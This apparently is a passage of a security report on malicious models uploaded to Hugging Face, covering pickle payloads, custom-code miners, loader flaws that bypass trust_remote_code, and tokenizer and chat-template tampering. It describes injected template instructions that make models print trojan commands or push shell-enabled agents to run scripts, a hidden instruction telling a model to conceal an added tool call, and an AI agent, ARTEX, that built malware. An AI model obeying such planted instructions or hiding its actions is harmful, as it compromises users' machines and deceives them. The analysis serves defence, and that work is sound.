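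In early 2025 ReversingLabs, another security firm, reported two more models with reverse shells that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged, and called the technique nullifAI. PyTorch files are normally ZIP archives with a pickle inside, but these two were 7z archives, which is probably why the scanner missed them. The pickles were also damaged just after the malicious part. The loader ran the attacker's code before it reached the damage and stopped with an error, while the scanner checked that the whole file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions. ReversingLabs tested this with a harmless pickle of its own and found that one extra byte near the end made the scanner miss the dangerous function, although the code still ran.

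A data-only format would have stopped both models. However, PyTorch's standard loading function can't open a 7z archive, so a victim would have had to unpack the file first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like tests of a new method than finished attacks. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed its scanner to handle damaged pickles.

Attackers have kept using pickle since then. A third security firm, Rapid7, found pickle-based PyTorch files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control the machine from elsewhere. On 27 March 2026, somebody uploaded a supposed copy of Qwen2, Alibaba's family of open language models. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the discoverers' advisory, describes a configuration file for a standard Qwen2 model beside a 10.2 KB weight file. Real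 weights for that configuration would take up about 300 MB. The small file was a pickle that opened a reverse shell. It used an archive format from older versions of PyTorch that the hub's scanners apparently could not read. At the time of discovery, each scanner showed either "No issue" or a check still in the queue. The repository had 108 downloads in three days.

A data-only format would have stopped this attack too, but PyTorch's default restriction should already have blocked it on an up-to-date machine, because the payload called a function that is not on the approved list. The advisory says that loading the model in the ordinary way opens the shell, which seems right only for older versions of PyTorch or programs that turn the restriction off. A current PyTorch with default settings should also have blocked goober2. A data-only format would have stopped all of these pickle attacks,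 but only some users still needed that protection.

### Scripts and custom code

In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word, changing it only to tell users to download the repository and run one of its scripts. The script showed fake model-loading and training output, then fetched a command from a public web page and ran it. On Windows this led to an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS the command failed silently.

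The user ran the attacker's program directly, without a loader, so the weight format made no difference. The attackers could also replace the malware through the web page without touching the repository, so a user who had pinned the download to one version would still have received whatever command was on the page that day.

HiddenLayer found six more repositories, under another account, with a nearly identical script. Five of them had "GGUF" in their names. Such a name may reassure people who have heard that GGUF files are safe, but the repository can also contain other files that are not.

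The trending repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that look automatically generated, such as a first and last name followed by three digits.

A larger campaign, which began in September 2026, used custom code. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the firm Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on GPU servers with the serving programs Xinference and GPUStack. If `trust_remote_code` was on, the attacker's Python code ran before any weights loaded and installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's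 hardware. The miner was disguised as a Linux system process, restarted itself if stopped, and removed rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

The most downloaded of these repositories, with 28,412 downloads by 28 October, contained no real model and no weights, so a safer weight format would not have stopped it. The hub's scanners missed it because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code would do. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the linked accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

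This campaign also has the clearest evidence of harm of any of these cases. According to Antipov, the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, and the researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment. The machines stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

In November 2026 JFrog uncovered a campaign of malicious models and concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent built for attacking computer systems, had made, uploaded and tested them during one of its tasks (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). ARTEX was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

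The agent's first model was a fake version of Meta's Llama with three ways to run the same credential-stealing code. The configuration file pointed to custom Python files, two pickle files contained the code, and the chat template included code meant to escape its sandbox. PyTorch's default restriction blocks these pickles. Transformers blocks the template attack by running templates in a sandbox, but some servers don't use one, and the attack could work there. A data-only format would have removed the pickles but not the other two ways to run the code.

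Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with custom code and no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning on it. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Nine of them had only tested how a tokenizer loader handles malformed files. JFrog found no sign that any outside victim's machine had sent data back.

### Attacks in GGUF files

The campaigns Düzgün describes are the closest thing to a direct test of the format, because all the malicious models were GGUF files. On 26 November 2026, Malspark, the project he writes for, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models from two accounts, which together had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Faisal (2026) adds in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so the scan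 flagged about one GGUF repository in 45,000.

The first account, Mir2k, published two "uncensored" models, meaning versions with the original developer's refusals removed. Each had a Windows remote access trojan in the unread space after the last tensor. To start the trojan, the attacker changed the chat template so that every conversation included a hidden instruction for the model to begin each reply with a command for the user to paste into PowerShell, the Windows command-line program. That command found the model file on the user's disk, copied the trojan out of it and ran it.

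ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k's templates were harmless when the models went online and that the attacker altered them only on 26 November, two to four days later. Anyone who checked a template on the first day would have found nothing wrong. The two models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. People who downloaded them before the change, probably a large part of the total, got the trojan without the instruction that starts it.

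The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and did not hide a program in the file. Instead, when the user's message contained a phrase such as "What is", the model's template inserted a false system instruction to download a script from the internet and run it. A chat program without tools can't do that, so the attack was aimed at agents with shell access, which can run commands on the user's computer. The phrase is so common that almost any working session would trigger the attack. A model this small might not reliably follow the instruction, and the investigators did not recover the script.

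Neither attack ran code when the user loaded the model, so in that narrow sense the format did what its designers intended. But the attacks were still possible even though the repositories already met the test's conditions, with data-only weights and no pickle.

Safetensors would have made the first attack slightly harder, because its parser rejects extra bytes at the end of a file. The attacker could still have hosted the trojan on a website and had the model print a command to download it. The second attack needed only a chat template, so it could have worked just as well with safetensors weights.

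Hugging Face has since disabled all five repositories. By then the download count had reached 2,807, according to Faisal. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found on 29 November that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, a program for running models locally with its own model library. The copy showed 173 downloads. He found that its published digital fingerprint exactly matched the malicious file's.

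### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Rapid7's trojans and the six repositories linked to the fake OpenAI model. "Stopped" means the attack fails if the weights are data-only and the loader does not accept pickle files.

| Case | Route | What the user has to do | Stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| goober2, 2024 | Pickle weight file | Load the model without restrictions on pickle | Yes |
| nullifAI, 2025 | Pickle in a 7z archive | Unpack the file, then load it without restrictions | Yes |
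| Fake Qwen2, March 2026 | Pickle in an old archive format | Load the model without restrictions on pickle | Yes |
| Fake OpenAI model, May 2026 | Separate script | Run the script by hand | No |
| Miners, from September 2026 | Custom code | Load the model with `trust_remote_code` on | No |
| AI agent's fake Llama, November 2026 | Custom code, pickle and chat template | Allow custom code, load pickle without restrictions, or run the template without a sandbox | Only the pickle route |
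| AI agent's model without weights, November 2026 | Custom code | Load the model with `trust_remote_code` on | No |
| Mir2k, November 2026 | Chat template and a trojan after the weights | Paste a command that the model prints | No |
| timdedid, November 2026 | Chat template | Use the model in an agent with shell access | No |

These results are expected from the format's design. The cases also show that attackers used the other routes several times in 2026, and that at least one of those campaigns made money.

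### Whether attacks have moved or become harder

Displacement occurs when attackers move from a closed route to one that is still open. In the table, the cases from 2024 and 2025 all use pickle and most of the later ones don't, so a reader could easily infer that displacement has happened and might conclude that data-only formats have achieved little.

Even if the attackers did move to newer routes, closing the pickle route still leaves them fewer options and probably reduces the number of victims, though not to zero. With an unrestricted pickle loader, the victim only has to load the model. The newer routes usually also need a permission, a script or command that the user runs by hand, or an agent that already has access to the machine. Many people who download a malicious model probably won't provide any of these.

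An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose there are 100 attempts through pickle, each consisting of one user trying to run one malicious model, and half succeed, compromising 50 machines. Suppose also that closing the pickle route makes attackers give up on 40 of the attempts and move the other 60 to a route that succeeds one time in five. The number of compromised machines then falls to 12, a 76% drop, even though most of the attempts moved.

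In general, the share of the harm that remains is the share of attempts that move, multiplied by the new success rate and divided by the old one. Here that is 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.24. Changing the assumptions changes the result a good deal:

| Assumption (illustration only) | Calculation | Compromised machines |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle stays open | 100 × 0.5 | 50 |
| 60 attempts move and 40 stop | 60 × 0.2 | 12 |
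| 60 move, 40 stay with pickle, and one user in ten still has a loader that runs it | 60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 14 |
| All 100 attempts move | 100 × 0.2 | 20 |
| 60 move, to a route as easy as pickle was | 60 × 0.5 | 30 |
| Attackers respond with 250 attempts on the new route | 250 × 0.2 | 50 |

The benefit could therefore be large even if every attacker switched to another route, as long as the new route is harder and the number of attempts stays about the same, though neither condition is certain.

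How much harder the new routes are for attackers depends on the user. Someone who turns on `trust_remote_code` for every model to avoid the prompt is about as exposed to custom code as they once were to pickle. So is a server whose administrator has left the permission on. *Facehugger Vulnerabilities in Hugging Face Diffusers Open Door to Supply Chain Attacks* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) also reports flaws that let a repository run code without that permission. Agents may be the more serious problem in the long run. A person who sees an odd PowerShell line can decide not to paste it, but an agent with standing permission to run commands may run it without asking anyone. As more people give agents that permission, the success rate of attacks like timdedid's should rise, even if the weight format and the attack stay the same.

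The number of attempts could also grow. The operator of the miners replaced the deleted repositories with 19 more in a few days, and the ARTEX agent published 13 in one day, though most were only tests. If uploads like these take almost no money or effort, an attacker may fairly easily make up for a fall in the success rate from one half to one fifth by uploading more. The 250 attempts in the last row are only two and a half times the original number.

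The calculation also counts every compromised machine as equally harmful. A reverse shell on a company's model server that holds credentials for other systems in memory can do far more damage than a cryptocurrency miner that an administrator shuts down in six minutes.

Finally, the starting rate of one half assumes unrestricted pickle loading. It is too high for users whose PyTorch already blocks malicious pickles, so the calculation overstates what they gain from the format.

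### Why the cases cannot prove displacement

The mix of cases in the table depends heavily on what the investigators were looking for. JFrog concentrated its 2024 scans on model files, especially PyTorch and Keras, because attackers could already use published methods to run code through them, and it found mostly PyTorch files. Malspark looked for altered templates and hidden bytes, and found GGUF files. Its scan is the only one of these with a usable denominator, because it covered the whole hub, but it has no count of malicious pickles from the same day for comparison. Its count of five includes only models with signs that the scan could detect, not all malicious models on Hugging Face.

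Some of these discoveries also depended on luck. Pluto Security found the first wave of miners through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. The ARTEX agent was exposed when it ran its own malware 14 seconds after the upload and published its own API key and database password. More careful attackers would not have made these mistakes, and these cases cannot show which routes they prefer.

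Download counts don't fix this, because they are a poor measure of victims. The fake OpenAI model had the highest count by far, but most of its downloads were probably fake. Many of Mir2k's downloads came before the template included the instruction to run the trojan. For the miners, one repository had more than 28,000 downloads, but the researchers saw only nine machines mining. The true number of victims may be much higher, since nobody could watch every machine, but the download count gives little idea of how much higher. Comparing total downloads by route would mostly show whose counts had been inflated.

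Some of the evidence also suggests that attackers did not simply move from pickle to other routes. Pickle attacks continued in March 2026, and the AI agent included pickles in its first model that November. Attackers could use custom code and chat templates well before 2026, so they did not have to wait for safetensors to close the pickle route. The people behind the uploads also seem to have changed. Several of the early pickle models look like the work of researchers, while the 2026 campaigns mostly targeted passwords, wallets and computing power. If criminals arrived late and chose the routes that scanners checked least, the record would look the same even if no attacker had switched.

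The ARTEX agent's second model is the closest example of an attacker switching from pickles to custom code. Within five hours, the same account went from publishing a repository with two malicious pickles to publishing one with no weight files. But the first model already contained the custom code, so the agent only dropped the pickles and did not find a new method. Dropping them also left a pickle scanner with nothing to check, so the agent more likely did it because of scanning than because of the spread of safetensors.

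To measure the effect of the format, researchers would need a comparison group, such as a similar hub where pickle remained the normal way to store weights, or at least one hub's full record of removed models, sorted by attack route, from before and after the change in format. None of these investigations had either. In the same period, PyTorch began restricting pickle by default, Hugging Face improved its scanner, and more people started running agents that can act on their machines. Any of these changes could have drawn attackers away from pickle even without safetensors.

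## Reported flaws that let configuration files run code beside safe weights

The malicious models with custom code, such as the cryptocurrency miners, worked only on machines where someone had turned on `trust_remote_code`. Security researchers have also reported about a dozen flaws, most of them in 2026, that let repositories with safetensors weights run code even with that setting off. The flaws affected some versions of widely used loading software, and the weights could be harmless in every case. Users who left the setting off could reasonably expect to be protected from such code.

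### How auto_map leads the loader to Python code

When a library already includes a model's architecture, the configuration file only selects one of the library's classes and supplies its settings. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers this secure in Hugging Face's core libraries because the file can supply only simple JSON values and the library fixes the set of classes in advance.

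A custom architecture has no class in the library, so its configuration file needs an extra entry called `auto_map`. As Hugging Face documents it, the entry pairs each role the loader may have to fill, such as `AutoConfig` or `AutoModel`, with a reference to a repository and a class. Loading then goes roughly like this:

1. The loader reads the configuration file and finds `auto_map`.
2. It looks up the role it needs and gets a reference to a class in a Python file. That file can be in a different repository.
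3. It checks `trust_remote_code`. If the user has not given permission, it asks or stops.
4. It downloads the Python file and saves it in a cache folder on the user's disk.
5. It imports the file. Python runs every top-level statement in a file during import, so an attacker's code can run here even if nothing ever uses the class.
6. It creates the model from the class and fills in the weights.

The check in step 3 must come before the download and cover the same file, from the same repository and version, that the loader imports in step 5. Several of the reported flaws broke one of these conditions, though the `auto_map` entry is not itself a flaw.

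### Checks that miss the code the loader runs

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has roughly 7 million downloads a month. It loads a pipeline, which is a set of components such as a tokenizer and a decoder that turns numbers into pixels. A configuration file names the pipeline's class and can point to custom Python files. Zaban and Shani of the security firm Zafran use the name FaceHugger for a group of flaws that let these Python files run without permission.

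Diffusers loaded a pipeline in two phases. First, a download function checked for custom code and stopped if it found any that the user had not allowed. Then the library reread the configuration from disk to determine which Python file to import, and imported it without repeating the check. An attacker could therefore run code by getting the second phase to import a file that the first had missed. Three entries in the public vulnerability database cover five ways of doing this.

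The simplest flaw, CVE-2026-44827, was a text-handling mistake. When the user had not named a custom pipeline, the first phase handled the missing value correctly, so it found nothing to check. The second phase turned the missing value, which Python represents as `None`, into the file name `None.py` and imported that file if the repository had one. The attacker didn't have to change the configuration file, and the pipeline could still work normally.

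CVE-2026-45804 arose because the library requested the configuration file before the other files, and each request fetched the newest version unless the user had chosen a revision. An attacker could add a reference to custom code in the gap of about 0.3 seconds between the two requests. Hitting one particular victim this way is hardly feasible, but Zaban and Shani point out that it could work statistically on a popular repository. If a repository gets 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, an average of about 0.035 are in the gap at any moment (10,000 ÷ 86,400 × 0.3), so an attacker who keeps making the change and reverting it would catch about one user every 29 tries. Users who already had all the files in their cache were not exposed.

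OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes the other three ways, which share one entry, CVE-2026-44513:

- The user loads a model from one repository and a pipeline from another. The check searched the first repository's list of files, while the code was in the second.
- The user loads a model from a local folder and a pipeline from the hub. The library skipped the download function, and with it the check.
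- The user loads a local folder that contains custom component files. The library skipped the check here too.

In the first two cases, the victim has to name the attacker's pipeline. The last case is more troubling because a careful user may well download a repository first and load it from disk later.

In Diffusers 0.38.0, Hugging Face fixed all five flaws by moving the check into the function that every custom Python file must pass through before it loads. This is better than patching each flaw separately because it should also stop undiscovered variants.

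Transformers has had similar flaws. In one, custom code for generating text ran without permission if it was in a local folder. SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* shows a change that fixed this. Zaban and Shani also reported a flaw that affects people who have given permission. In some cases, the loader reads the configuration from one version of a repository but fetches the Python file from a newer one. It prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged this flaw.

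### Files written before the user consents

The CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a flaw in which steps 3 and 4 happen in the wrong order. A repository can include a Python file that changes how the model generates text. The Transformers function that handles such files downloads the file and copies it into the cache before it prompts the user for permission. If the user refuses, the code does not run, but the file stays on the disk.

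A later load that the user does trust might pick up the planted file from a reused cache. Because this requires a second failure and the flaw runs no code by itself, the severity score of 7.8 out of 10 in OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) seems high.

The affected versions are less certain than for the other flaws. The original note of 1 September listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 and said that no patch existed. CERT/CC later changed the range to 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, which OSV also lists. It is unclear whether a later release fixes the flaw or whether 5.16.1 was the newest version when the range changed. The note advises users to avoid using the function with untrusted repositories and to inspect or clear the cache periodically.

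### Software that overrides the user's refusal

Many companies serve language models with vLLM, which uses Transformers' loading functions, so it must pass the user's choice to them. Three reports between December 2025 and March 2026 showed that vLLM sometimes failed to do so.

- NVD's *CVE-2025-66448* concerns the configuration class for one family of NVIDIA models. It followed `auto_map` and ran what it found, whatever the user had chosen. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking repository whose entry pointed to code in a second one, so anyone who inspected the first would have seen no malicious Python.
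- OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) reports that vLLM went through the `auto_map` entries at start-up and ran the code they named without checking the setting. This happened before the server had accepted a single request.
- OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) found the permission written into vLLM's own code as "true" in two places, for a Nemotron model and a Kimi model. An administrator who had explicitly refused custom code could still get it. The developers' two earlier patches had not touched these files.

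Transformers had a related flaw in its code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241*, this code read `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration file and applied it to the parts of the model it loaded next. An attacker could therefore use a malicious repository to grant permission to run remote code on the victim's behalf. Checkmarx's *Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* lists versions before 5.5.0 as affected.

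### Configuration values that name code to run

A configuration value can also name a function that is already on the victim's machine. The attacker then doesn't need to supply a Python file, and the attack doesn't depend on `trust_remote_code`.

In January 2026 Unit 42 described this flaw in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's time series forecasting library Uni2TS, and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three use Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. One of Hydra's functions takes a name and some arguments from the configuration, imports whatever the name refers to, and calls it with those arguments. Malicious pickles run code in the same way. The libraries' developers used the function to create objects from their own classes and seem to have overlooked that it can also call any other function, including the Python built-ins that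 run text as code.

Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors weights. FlexTok could also read its configuration from `__metadata__`, the free-text entry in the safetensors header, so a single valid safetensors file could contain the whole attack. The parser handled the file correctly, and the code ran only because FlexTok passed the text to Hydra.

Hydra's maintainers added a warning and a list of forbidden functions, though the list was not yet in a release in January 2026. Attackers can easily get around the list because it only matches exact names, and a Python function can often be reached under another name through a different module. NVIDIA's fix for NeMo is stronger. It imports the target, checks what the name refers to, and refuses anything outside an approved set of classes and modules. Salesforce and the FlexTok team also used allowlists. By December 2025, Unit 42 had found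 no malicious models that used these flaws. But it counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way, and it did not report how many of those use it safely.

A related flaw, CVE-2026-4372, affected Transformers itself. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces it to three design decisions. The library copied every entry in the configuration file into its internal settings, including private ones. One private setting selects the routine for computing attention, which a language model uses to relate parts of a text to each other. If that setting's value looked like a repository name, the library downloaded a Python package from the repository and imported it without asking the user for confirmation. An attacker could trigger this by adding one line to an ordinary Llama configuration.

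The victim also needed an optional package called `kernels`. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372* lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security narrows this to 4.56.0 and later because the vulnerable path did not exist before then. The narrower range seems better founded. People downloaded those versions about 232 million times in six months, but `kernels` only about 1.7 million times. Pluto Security argues that requiring `kernels` concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, since the package is common on GPU servers that hold valuable credentials, but the requirement probably did both.

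Hugging Face's fix prevents the configuration file from specifying two private settings and requires permission for attention packages from outside an official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of allowed settings, because a list of forbidden ones protects only against anticipated dangers.

### Configuration that changes the weights without running code

A text file can also determine which weights the loader uses. Transformers splits models larger than 50 GB into several safetensors files and writes a JSON index that lists which file holds each tensor. In Hugging Face's example, the model has six files and the output layer is in the sixth.

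An attacker with access to such a repository could add a seventh file with altered values and edit the index so that the loader reads it instead of the sixth. The original six files would be unchanged, so anyone who compared only their checksums with the publisher's would find nothing wrong. All seven would be valid safetensors files, and no foreign code would run. Anyone checking a download therefore has to check the index as well as the weights.

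The main configuration file also sets the default numerical precision at which Transformers loads weights, so the numbers a model computes with can depend on that file as well as the weight file.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, searched for configuration files that might be dangerous in these and other ways. They crawled 150,000 Hugging Face repositories and applied simple rules, such as looking for web addresses, file paths, and model names that did not match the repository's own.

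| Possible risk | Repositories flagged | Share of the 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing files | 13,091 | 8.7% |
| Contacting a website | 1,324 | 0.9% |
| Fetching from another repository | 35,761 | 23.8% |

These numbers are very weak evidence of attacks. The researchers then examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories with ConfigScan, a tool in which one language model analyses the configuration file together with the repository's instructions and a second scores the analysis. ConfigScan cleared 998 of them, and a manual check confirmed the result. There were probably so many false alarms because the model name in a configuration file often records which model a fine-tuned copy started from, so a mismatch is normal.

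Ding and colleagues call the remaining two malicious, but they report only that both files refer to unknown repositories, which is suspicious but doesn't prove an attack. One of the two belongs to an account called HuggingWorm, which suggests it may be a researcher's demonstration. If the 1,000 were a random sample of the flagged repositories, which numbered at most about 50,000, around 100 of those repositories would be similar cases, with a 95% range from about 12 to about 360.

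The sample also gives no information about repositories that the rules did not flag. As the researchers describe them, the rules would probably miss the Hydra attacks and the attention flaw, because those need no web address or file path and can leave the model name unchanged.

### Whether fixing the bugs is enough

The obvious reply is that these are ordinary bugs, and developers fix bugs. The record supports this to a large extent.

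| Flaw | Affected versions | What it takes besides loading the attacker's model | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2025-66448 | Before 0.11.1 | A model that uses the affected configuration class | 0.11.1 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22807 | 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | Nothing | 0.14.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-27893 | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | One of two model types | 0.18.0 |
| Transformers, LightGlue | Before 5.5.0 | A LightGlue model | 5.5.0 |
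| Transformers, attention setting | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | The `kernels` package | 5.3.0 |
| Transformers, early file write | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | Use of the custom generation function, and a second failure before code runs | Unclear |
| Diffusers, `None.py` | Before 0.38.0 | Nothing | 0.38.0 |
| Diffusers, timing gap | Before 0.38.0 | A first download at the right moment, with no chosen revision | 0.38.0 |
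| Diffusers, three variants | Before 0.38.0 | A pipeline from elsewhere, or a local copy with custom components | 0.38.0 |
| NeMo | Before 2.3.2 | Use of this library | 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS | Before the fix | Use of this library | Update of 31 July 2025 |
| FlexTok | Before the fix | Use of this library | Update of June 2025 |

Users who run current versions of all their software are protected against nearly all of these flaws. Hugging Face released the fix for the attention flaw ten days after Pluto Security reported it, and the Diffusers fix took about six weeks.

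But a fix only helps people who know to install it. Hugging Face mentioned the attention flaw among routine changes in its release notes, and the public advisory followed 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads.

A more ambitious remedy is to build new architectures into the library, so that users don't need custom code and have no reason to turn on `trust_remote_code`. This would not have prevented most of the flaws in the table. The attention flaw worked with a standard Llama configuration. LightGlue was a built-in model, and so were the Nemotron and Kimi models for which vLLM overrode the user's refusal. Building in an architecture doesn't remove the functions that can fetch and run a stranger's Python file. A loader without such functions avoids the problem. llama.cpp comes close, since it runs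 only architectures built into it, although its parser has had memory flaws.

More flaws of this kind seem likely, though this is harder to judge. A burst of reports may only mean that more people have started looking, and some of these flaws were old. The one in NeMo had apparently existed since at least 2020. If researchers were just working through a backlog, the reports should eventually stop. But the attention flaw was new. Developers introduced it in August 2025, while tidying up a feature for downloading attention code that was only a few months old. Each new feature that fetches code from a hub adds a place where developers have to remember the check. Libraries that send every custom file through a single check, as Diffusers now does, will probably have fewer of these flaws.

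So far, the known campaigns have mostly used easier methods, such as custom code that the user allowed or scripts that the user ran by hand. These flaws matter most to people who refuse both and otherwise rely on safetensors. Pluto Security advises treating loading a model as running code, whatever the settings. That is sensible for a company server that loads strangers' models and holds cloud credentials. The flaws add less risk for someone who loads a well-known model from its maker's own account, because an attacker would usually have to take over that account first.

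## Experiments with altered tokenizers and chat templates

Most of the configuration attacks made the loader run Python code. An attacker can also change what a model reads and writes by editing its vocabulary or chat template, which requires neither Python in the repository nor a flaw in the loader.

### Swapping two words in a vocabulary

A tokenizer's vocabulary pairs pieces of text with numbers. The model computes only with the numbers, and it learned what each one stands for during training. If somebody edits the vocabulary afterwards, the weights don't change, so the model still processes each number as before.

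NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* illustrates the danger with BERT, an older language model. BERT's vocabulary assigns the number 9772 to "deny" and 3499 to "allow", and an attacker could swap these numbers.

| | Original vocabulary | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "allow" | 3499 | 9772 |
| "deny" | 9772 | 3499 |
| The user types "deny all unauthorized users" | 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 | 101, 3499, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |
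| The model answers with 9772 | Prints "deny" | Prints "allow" |

The numbers 101 and 102 mark the beginning and end of the text. After the swap, the model receives the same numbers that "allow all unauthorized users" used to produce. The last row applies to a chat model with the same two entries, because BERT doesn't write text.

A full swap of the numbers for "allow" and "deny" can hide some of its own effects. If a user asks for a firewall rule to deny unauthorized users, the model reads "allow" and may write a rule that lets them in. When it then describes the rule with the number for "allow", the user sees "deny", so the description matches the request even though the rule is wrong. The input and output errors can also cancel out. If the prompt tells the model to answer "deny" for anyone not on a list, the model reads "allow", answers "allow", and the user correctly sees "deny". The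 swap does much more damage when the model relies on what it learned about a word than when the prompt only uses the word as a label.

NVIDIA's example changes one entry in a tokenizer's vocabulary so that "deny" has the same number as "allow", 3499. The model then reads "deny" as "allow", but when it outputs 3499, the tokenizer could print either word. Common loading software accepts the altered file because it doesn't check that each number belongs to a single piece of text. The example is an illustration, not a measured trial. The misreading hardly needs testing because it follows from how a tokenizer works, but the effect of an edit on the model's answers is harder to predict. Many newer vocabularies also have separate entries for a word with a capital letter or a space before it, and an attacker would have to edit each one.

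### Vocabulary edits aimed at agents

An attacker can also replace a piece of text with something much longer. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) demonstrated this for HiddenLayer on Microsoft's Phi-4 by changing a single vocabulary string each time.

One edit changed the characters that follow "https" in a web address, so that every link the model wrote went through the attacker's server, which could record the request and pass it on. A second edit turned a command that lists files into one that deletes a file of stored settings. The third changed the bracket that closes a list of tool calls, which are the requests an agent makes to use other software. The new text added another tool call before the bracket, so every legitimate call was followed by one that sent the machine's passwords and access keys to the attacker. The attacker's server replied with an instruction to the model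 not to mention the extra call.

In all three cases the model computed the same numbers as before, and the tokenizer did the damage when it turned them into text. These are behaviour attacks, since no foreign program runs while the model loads. But if the model controls an agent that can run commands, the result may be as bad as loading a malicious pickle.

Divyanshu gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the edits work over long sessions. The deletion was also fairly easy to notice, because the command that had actually run appeared in the model's own report. But developers who fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) normally keep its vocabulary, so the edit can spread to their versions.

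### A token that activates in another model

*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), earlier titled *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, studies an attack on people who combine models. Two models often have different vocabularies, so a developer may copy entries from one model (the donor) into the other (the base), which is called tokenizer transplant. The text of an entry is easy to copy, but each entry also has a row of numbers in the weights, and the base can't use the donor's rows as they are.

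Common transplant tools get around this with the words both models share. They express the donor's row as a weighted sum of the donor's rows for shared words, then apply the same multipliers to the base's rows:

donor row ≈ β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

new base row = β₁b₁ + β₂b₂ + …

Here d₁ and b₁ are the donor's and the base's rows for the first shared word, and the β values are the multipliers. An attacker can choose multipliers that give a harmless row in the donor and a harmful one in the base. Suppose there are two shared words, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) in the donor and (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the base. Multipliers of 1 and −1 give (0, −0.1) in the donor, which is close to zero, and (2, 0) in the base, which is large. A model picks its next token by comparing each row with its current internal state, so it will often pick a token whose row is large and points where those states usually point.

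Liu and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs of five small models, using three sets of 256 prompts. In 10 pairs, the planted token appeared in at least half of the base model's responses to at least one set, but in no more than 5% of the donor's responses to any set. They then used one Gemma donor against 13 base models from five families, with a separate planted row for each base. For eight of them, the token appeared on average in over 99% of the base model's responses, and in at most 3% of the donor's. In some pairs, the base model only repeated the token. The attacker chooses the token's text, which could be an insult or a hidden tag.

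Further training removed the token mainly for prompts similar to the training text. In two pairs, it still appeared in more than 87% of responses to a very different kind of prompt.

This attack is narrower than a vocabulary edit. It has no effect until someone does a transplant, and the attacker has to add a row to the donor's weights, which anyone comparing the weight file with the original would notice. But the altered file can still be valid safetensors, and the attack needs no code.

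### Templates that escape into Python

Whether a malicious chat template can run code on the host depends on the software that renders it. The usual template engine, Jinja, is written in Python. Without a sandbox, a template can use ordinary values to reach Python's internals, and from there call functions that run commands on the host.

The 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, which ran templates without a sandbox, was of this kind. OSV's *llama-cpp-python vulnerable to Remote Code Execution by Server-Side Template Injection* (2024) rates its severity at 9.6 out of 10. MITRE, which maintains the public list of software flaws, lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected.

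Nearly two years later, the same mistake turned up in SGLang, a program for serving language models to many users. In April 2026 CERT/CC reported that the SGLang function that ranks documents by relevance to a query ran templates in Jinja's ordinary environment. A malicious GGUF file could stay inactive on the server until a request reached that function, when its template would run the attacker's code. The recommended fix is to use Jinja's built-in sandboxed environment. The maintainers had not responded when CERT/CC published the notice.

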